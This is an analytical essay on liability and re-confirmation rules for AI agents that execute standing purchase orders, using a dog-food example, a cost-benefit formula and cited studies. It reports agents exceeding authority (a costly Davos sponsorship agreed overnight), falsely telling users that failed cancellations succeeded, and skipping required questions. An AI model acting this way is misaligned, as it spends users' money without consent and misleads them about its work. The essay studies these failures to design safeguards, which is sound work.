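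They acknowledge that the model doesn't yield a unique liability rule, and propose that responsibility fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. They make the provider responsible for failing to respect a revocation, so version A has the same outcome as under the notice-based rule. A revocation must also cancel active credentials and stop pending actions, so a provider couldn't defend itself by showing only that it had saved Dana's message.

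Their proposal covers the other versions less well. They make account holders responsible for misconduct, such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding warnings, but an honest user who forgets an old order, as in version D, doesn't fit any of their categories. They also say little about a bank or shop that ignores a user's "stop", because most of the duties they give platforms are about letting certified agents in.

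*Acting with AI* starts with the interaction log and looks for where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, the paper compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The paper would consider holding the companies behind the agent liable if they had set no spending cap and required no confirmation. If an agent pursues a goal the user never had, the paper favours strict product liability for the developer.

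Dana's order doesn't fit either pattern well. She chose the food, the shop and the price limit, so the agent had little choice of method, and it pursued the goal she had given it. In version A, however, the log would show that her authorisation ended on 8 June, which suggests that the provider should bear the loss. In version D, the log records no end to her authorisation, which suggests that Dana should pay.

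However, the paper also proposes that agents periodically check that they are still following the user's goals, especially in long-running tasks. An agent that ordered dog food for years without asking might fail that standard even if nobody had told it to stop, whereas the provider would owe nothing under the notice-based rule. The paper limits this duty to proportionate checks at foreseeable high-risk moments, and it concedes that users may come to approve requests out of habit. Under that limit, an agent probably wouldn't need to check before buying a fourth monthly bag of dog food for $180, but it might before making a fourth monthly payment of $18,000.

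## When an agent should ask again

Whether a $180 order justifies a check depends on how much the check burdens the user and how much loss it is likely to prevent. Kolt asks whether an agent should periodically seek its user's consent and, if so, in which circumstances and how often. Existing payment rules don't settle this for AI agents, so for now providers mostly decide.

Re-confirmation is an AI agent's occasional check with its user, before a purchase, that a standing instruction still holds. In Dana's case, the agent would ask whether the dog still eats this food. An agent seeks clarification, by contrast, when it can't tell what the user means, and Dana's instruction of 1 March was clear. Asking her to approve each purchase would have given her a chance to refuse every month, but it would have removed much of the reason for having an agent. Notifying her after each purchase would take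 little of her attention, but on 14 June it would have come too late for that order, because the shop doesn't take the food back. It could have prevented only the July order.

### An illustrative rule

An agent should ask if the loss that the question is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of asking. Let:

- p be the chance that the instruction is outdated;
- L be the loss the user couldn't recover if the agent bought anyway;
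- c be the cost to the user of the interruption;
- r be the share of approvals that users give without reading.

If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c, and a share r of the outdated orders still go through because she approves them unread. The agent should therefore ask when:

(1 − r) × p × L > c

The chance p that an instruction is outdated grows with t, the number of months since the user gave or last confirmed it. The simplest assumption is that an instruction is equally likely to become outdated in any month, however long it has run. Then p = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the monthly rate at which instructions become outdated.

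These figures are invented. Suppose λ is 0.05 a month, so that an instruction stays current for 20 months on average. After three months, roughly the age of Dana's instruction on 14 June, p is about 14%. If users approve half of all prompts unread and an interruption costs $2, the left side for the $180 order is about $12.50, so the agent should ask. For a $10 bag of treats it is about $0.70, so the agent should buy it without asking.

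L can be much smaller than the price. If the shop took back sealed bags and Dana lost only $20 in shipping, the left side would be about $1.40, and the question would no longer be worth asking.

The result also depends heavily on r. The table shows the left side for an order of $180 that she can't return.

| Months since last confirmation | Chance that the instruction is outdated | Half approved unread | 80% approved unread | 95% approved unread |
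|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $4.39 | $1.76 | $0.44 |
| 3 | 14% | $12.54 | $5.01 | $1.25 |
| 6 | 26% | $23.33 | $9.33 | $2.33 |
| 12 | 45% | $40.61 | $16.24 | $4.06 |

If users approve half of the prompts unread, the agent should ask before every monthly order, which means the user approves each purchase. But people who get the same question every month will probably read it less often. If the unread share rises to 80%, a monthly question costs more than it saves. At 95%, the agent should wait about five months between questions.

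### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses a constant risk that the order is outdated. This is reasonable for adult dog food but not for puppy food, because the risk rises sharply as the dog grows. The rule also counts only one order. If Dana wouldn't have noticed the charges until after the September order, a question in June could have saved her $720 instead of $180. The rule also leaves out two reasons not to ask: Dana might miss the question and the dog run out of food, and each prompt affects how carefully she reads the next one.

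In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model for single tasks with many steps. The model assumes that each step may go wrong and that one mistake spoils every later step. It adds up the time a user spends confirming the work so far, finding the first error, and waiting while the agent redoes the steps from there. It works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the total. The researchers tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

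However, that model treats a step as settled once the user confirms it. This makes sense for a half-hour task, but an instruction Dana confirmed in March can be wrong by June.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Current agents often fail to ask even when their instructions require it. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on simulated bookings. In one set of cases, the agent's notes recorded that the user was undecided about a requirement, such as a nonstop flight, and wanted the agent to ask before booking. The agents asked in only 46% of these cases. The rate ranged from 13% to 92% across models, and the model with the best overall score asked in 42%.

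Liu also counted unnecessary questions, which usually gets less attention. A simple program with fixed rules asked every question the situation required and no others, so the agents had all the information they needed to do the same. The models that asked the most unnecessary questions also tended to score worst overall, partly because the smallest ones kept repeating themselves. Telling two of the models to ask when unsure didn't clearly improve their results. Liu ran most of the models with their reasoning mode off and didn't test the leading proprietary ones, which may do better.

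*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) compared 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human judgements. Fifteen people acted as shoppers in 270 scenarios and decided whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. Even when the product suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were possible, 37 of 63 judgements were against an automatic purchase. Across the scenarios, people wanted the agent to confirm first about half the time, but the models did so 4% of the time.

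Two of the results bear on L. When the instruction gave the models fairly broad discretion, they bought in 91% to 99% of cases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the user's limit. They almost always stopped once the price exceeded the limit. An agent like this wouldn't check with Dana if the price of the food rose from $120 to $180, because her limit was $200. The models were also inconsistent about final sales. They held back from 92% of non-returnable clothing purchases under the most cautious instruction, but from only 17% when the user told them to just buy the best match.

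Shimizu and colleagues gave the models a written policy for each person, listing briefly when that person wanted to be asked. The share of cases in which the models asked rose from 4% to 32%, and every model made fewer purchases that the person hadn't allowed. But the models also became too cautious about some purchases, failing to make 36% of those the person would have let them make automatically, up from 15%.

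The people in this study were role-playing and often disagreed, so their answers are a rough guide to what real customers want. None of the scenarios varied the age of the instruction, and Liu's didn't test a months-old standing order either.

### How people respond to prompts

People generally want agents to ask before acting. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students who used a general-purpose agent, 15 wanted better previews of its actions and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. The paper describes "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission.

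People's responses to the prompts are less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. Another decided only on actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, including all seven that exceeded the user's request. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

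The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 on spending. They then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

| Unrequested action | Approved by those who decided on everything | Approved by those with an automated reviewer | Approved by those who had set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
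| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The comparison isn't quite fair to the third group, because its members saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", and those who had chosen "never" weren't counted. Nobody was spending real money, and some participants may have liked the idea of insurance. Still, Yan's results suggest that if a user decides in March that the agent should ask her about spending, that decision alone doesn't protect her well in June.

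The best evidence on r comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

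If everyone who approved the command did so without reading it, r was about 83% early on and 95% later. With the invented figures for Dana's order, asking again after three months would be worthwhile at 83%, where the left side is about $4.30, but not at 95%, where it is $1.25. The true r may be lower, since some testers may have read the command and misjudged it, and people are probably more careful with their own money. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Such a reviewer could help decide when to interrupt Dana, but it can't find out what her dog eats now unless that is recorded somewhere it can read.

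The same article gives some reason to hope that users will pay attention to occasional questions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This is partly because plans contain more to object to. But plans are also rarer and more interesting to read than repeated requests to run commands, and so are requests to re-confirm an instruction.

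People tend to switch off approval prompts when they get too many they can't interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of failures with agents that work on users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

### Older rules on expiry and reminders

Lawmakers dealt with old payment instructions long before AI agents existed. In US cheque law, a bank doesn't have to pay an ordinary cheque presented more than six months after its date. According to the official comment in D.C. Code's *Bank not obliged to pay check more than 6 months old*, banks regard such a cheque as stale and normally consult the customer before paying it. They are still allowed to pay because they sometimes know the customer wants them to, as with dividend cheques.

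Under this rule, age alone can be a reason to ask, even if the signature is genuine and nothing else looks wrong. No equivalent rule covers a payment mandate without an expiry date. But the cheque rule protects the bank more than the customer, because a bank that pays an old cheque in good faith can still charge her account. Under the same time limit, Dana's instruction wouldn't have been stale until September. A standing order also differs from a cheque because each bag Dana accepts without complaint is some evidence that she still wants the food.

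The US rule on varying debits instead requires notice when the payment amount changes. eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers* requires this notice 10 days ahead, while the customer can still stop the payment, and lets her choose to skip notices about trivial changes. Both features are worth copying, although the rule would not require notice for an order like Dana's, whose price never changes.

Subscription law deals more directly with customers who forget. The US Federal Trade Commission's "click-to-cancel" rule of 2024 would have required sellers to get a customer's affirmative agreement to recurring charges. According to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), it would also have barred sellers from relying on inertia or confusion and from making it harder to cancel than to sign up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the Commission had skipped a required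 economic analysis.

That decision brought back a rule from 1973. The rule covers only "prenotification plans", as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. A book club, the classic example, announces each selection and ships it unless the member declines in time. The Commission began consulting on a replacement in March 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026).

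Some states already go further. California requires many sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to remind customers once a year what they are paying and how to cancel. A reminder costs little to send and doesn't interrupt a service that people want. But the subscription continues if the customer ignores the email, so the reminder does little to help the people most likely to have forgotten.

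### Expiry dates and triggers

A standing instruction should have an expiry date that depends on what the agent is buying. Six months seems reasonable for adult dog food, but for puppy food the agent might need to ask again after two or three. The expiry has to be built into the software that releases the payment. A reminder in the agent's memory isn't enough, because Liu's agents skipped more than half of the questions they should have asked according to their notes. Short-lived payment tokens don't solve the problem either if the agent can renew them without the user.

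Some events should prompt an agent to ask the user again even before an instruction expires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that agents stop for approval when an action is irreversible, expensive or new to the agent, when it affects other people, or when the agent is unsure what the user wants. Goodwin recommends pausing for unusual merchants, unusual amounts and new payment methods.

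These lists are sensible protection against fraud and misunderstanding, but most of their triggers would miss an outdated instruction. The June order was the fourth identical purchase from the same shop. Novelty is a misleading test here, because a repeated order gets less scrutiny the longer it runs, while it becomes more likely to be outdated. Irreversibility would catch the June order, but the *Guide* counts every purchase as irreversible, so the user would be back to approving each one.

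Better triggers for standing orders would include:

- evidence that contradicts the instruction, such as the vet's email;
- a sign that the user has replaced the product, such as a receipt for a different dog food;
- a price jump, even if the new price is within her limit;
- a return, a complaint or a long pause in orders.

Shimizu and colleagues tested a design in which a second, cheaper model checked each proposed purchase and interrupted only if the product information didn't settle the shopper's main concern. Under the instructions that gave the agents the most freedom, it issued 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had asked every time, and it stopped every purchase that lacked the necessary information. A similar check could look at how old an instruction is and what has happened since.

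Users also differ in how often they want to hear from an agent. Shimizu and colleagues used 30 to 40 of a person's decisions to predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase, typically with 79% accuracy. For the one participant they tested across domains, preferences about clothes were a poor predictor of preferences about hotels.

Providers should be careful about which decisions they learn from. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A provider that offers to stop asking after a thousand approvals may be wrongly assuming that a tired user trusts the agent.

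The wording of the question also matters. If the agent asks "Approve $180 to the pet shop?", Dana may say yes out of habit, having paid that amount three times before. The agent can instead ask about the fact that may have changed: "Is your dog still on this food? You last confirmed it on 1 March."

### When the user doesn't answer

Many questions will go unanswered, so the provider has to decide how the agent should treat silence. If the agent takes silence as consent, it repeats the book-club model and fails people who have stopped paying attention. But treating silence as refusal could leave someone without food or medicine.

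The better choice depends on which mistake is worse. Let m be the harm if the agent holds back an order that the user does want. If she stays silent, the agent should hold the order when:

p × L > (1 − p) × m

With p at 14% and L at $180, the agent should hold the order if m is less than about $29. If running out means only a trip to the supermarket, waiting is better. If the dog would miss a prescription diet it needs, the agent should probably buy. It could also buy the smallest bag, which keeps the dog fed while limiting the loss if the diet has changed.

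An agent that asks early will face this choice less often. Asking 10 days before the order, as in the rule on varying debits, leaves time for a reminder through another channel. Dana should also know from the start what the agent will do if she doesn't reply.

Once Dana has told an AI agent to stop, it should need a new instruction before it buys again, however long she stays silent. The agent shouldn't follow the CFPB's rule for recurring debits, which lets a bank resume them if a customer who stopped them by phone never sends the written confirmation the bank asked for.

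### One place to revoke, and a record of the last answer

Dana should be able to see all her standing instructions on one page, with the date she last confirmed each one and a button to withdraw it. The withdrawal would have to apply to the schedule, any sub-agents and the payment token. Goodwin advises that a withdrawal should take effect before the next transaction.

The system that blocked the payment should confirm that a cancellation worked, because the agent's own report may be wrong. Liu also had agents try to cancel subscriptions on sites that tried to keep the customer. The agents failed in 440 attempts, and in 184 of those they told the user they had succeeded. Most of the false reports came from a few weak models, and nine of the 17 models cancelled every time. But a user who gets a false report has no reason to call the shop or the bank.

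The provider should also keep a record of each re-confirmation. Goodwin says that a checkbox isn't enough and that the record should show what the consumer reviewed, when, and under what conditions. For a standing order, that means the wording of the question, the facts included in it, and her answer. A count of the other prompts she had received that day would also be useful, since an approval after 50 of them is weak evidence that she read the question. The shop and the bank don't need most of this. They would learn more from the date of the last confirmation alone than from a signature from March.

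### Whether a confirmation should move the loss

If Dana reads a clear question on 14 June and says yes, she should bear the loss. She knew about the new diet, and the agent gave her a chance to stop the order. Her answer is also a new authorisation, so the shop and the bank can rely on it under most existing rules.

Providers may use confirmation prompts to protect themselves. Suppose a provider has to repay users for outdated orders unless they confirmed them. If the $180 order has a 14% chance of being outdated, each prompt saves the provider about $25 in expected liability, whether or not the user reads it. The provider also doesn't bear c, the cost of interrupting the user. It would therefore ask far more often than is good for users, who would read less and less of what they approved. The prompts would then prevent few losses and mainly shift them from the provider to users.

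A confirmation should therefore count fully in favour of the shop and the bank, which usually can't see how the provider obtained it. It should protect the provider only if the question named the instruction and any evidence that had raised doubt about it, and if refusing was as easy as approving. A provider that sends dozens of routine prompts a day should also have to show that the question stood out from them.

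A prompt also shouldn't undo a cancellation without the user realising. If Dana had told the agent on 8 June to stop, and it had asked her on 14 June to "confirm your monthly order", she might have taken this for the last step in cancelling, or tapped yes without thinking. The provider shouldn't be able to rely on her answer unless the agent mentioned the cancellation when it asked.

Users could abuse the system as well, by approving an order and later saying they hadn't read the question. They would have no practical way to prove what they read, and believing them every time would make confirmation worthless. Judging the quality of the confirmation prompt avoids both problems, because the provider's records show what the user saw.

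### Versions D and E

In version D, Dana told nobody about the new diet, and the agent had no evidence of it. On the invented figures, which assume that half of all approvals are unread, the agent should have asked her. She would then have had a 50% chance of reading the question and saving the $180.

The agent's failure to ask doesn't by itself mean the provider should pay. With r at 95%, the same calculation gives the opposite answer, and nobody has measured λ for dog food. A court shouldn't have to estimate r or λ to settle a $180 dispute. *Acting with AI* would require periodic checks as part of a "Reasonable Agent" standard, but a reasonableness standard is expensive to apply to small purchases.

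A fixed deadline would be simpler. For the first six months after a user last gave or confirmed an instruction, she could bear the loss from it if she hasn't withdrawn it. After that, the provider could bear the loss. The June order came after 105 days, so Dana would still pay for it. If nobody had asked her to confirm the instruction by September, the provider would pay for the order on 14 September. It could easily avoid this by asking her one good question and holding the order if she didn't reply. The deadline would modify the notice-based rule for users who have simply forgotten an instruction, and they would have to answer two questions a year. The six-month period is taken from cheques and may be too long for some products.

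In version E, the vet's email was in a mailbox that the agent reads. If the agent never opened it, the case is the same as version D. If it did, the chance that the order was outdated rose from 14% to perhaps 90%. The left side of the rule is then $81 with half of approvals unread and still about $8 with 95% unread. Even at 95%, a $10 order would justify a question. In that case, the agent should have asked on 8 June, when the email arrived, and mentioned the email in the question. If Dana didn't answer, it should have held the order unless going without it would cost her more than $1,620.

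If the agent asked such a question and Dana approved the order anyway, she should bear the whole loss, because she may have had a reason, such as a second dog. If the agent had recorded the new diet and bought the old food without asking, the provider should bear most of it. The case is harder if the agent opened the email but didn't connect it with the order. The *STALE* tests suggest that this will happen often. If the provider were liable only when its agent had recorded the change, it could avoid liability by having the agent record as little as possible. Making the provider liable whenever its agent opened a message that plainly contradicted an order would remove that incentive, though some providers might then stop their agents from reading email.
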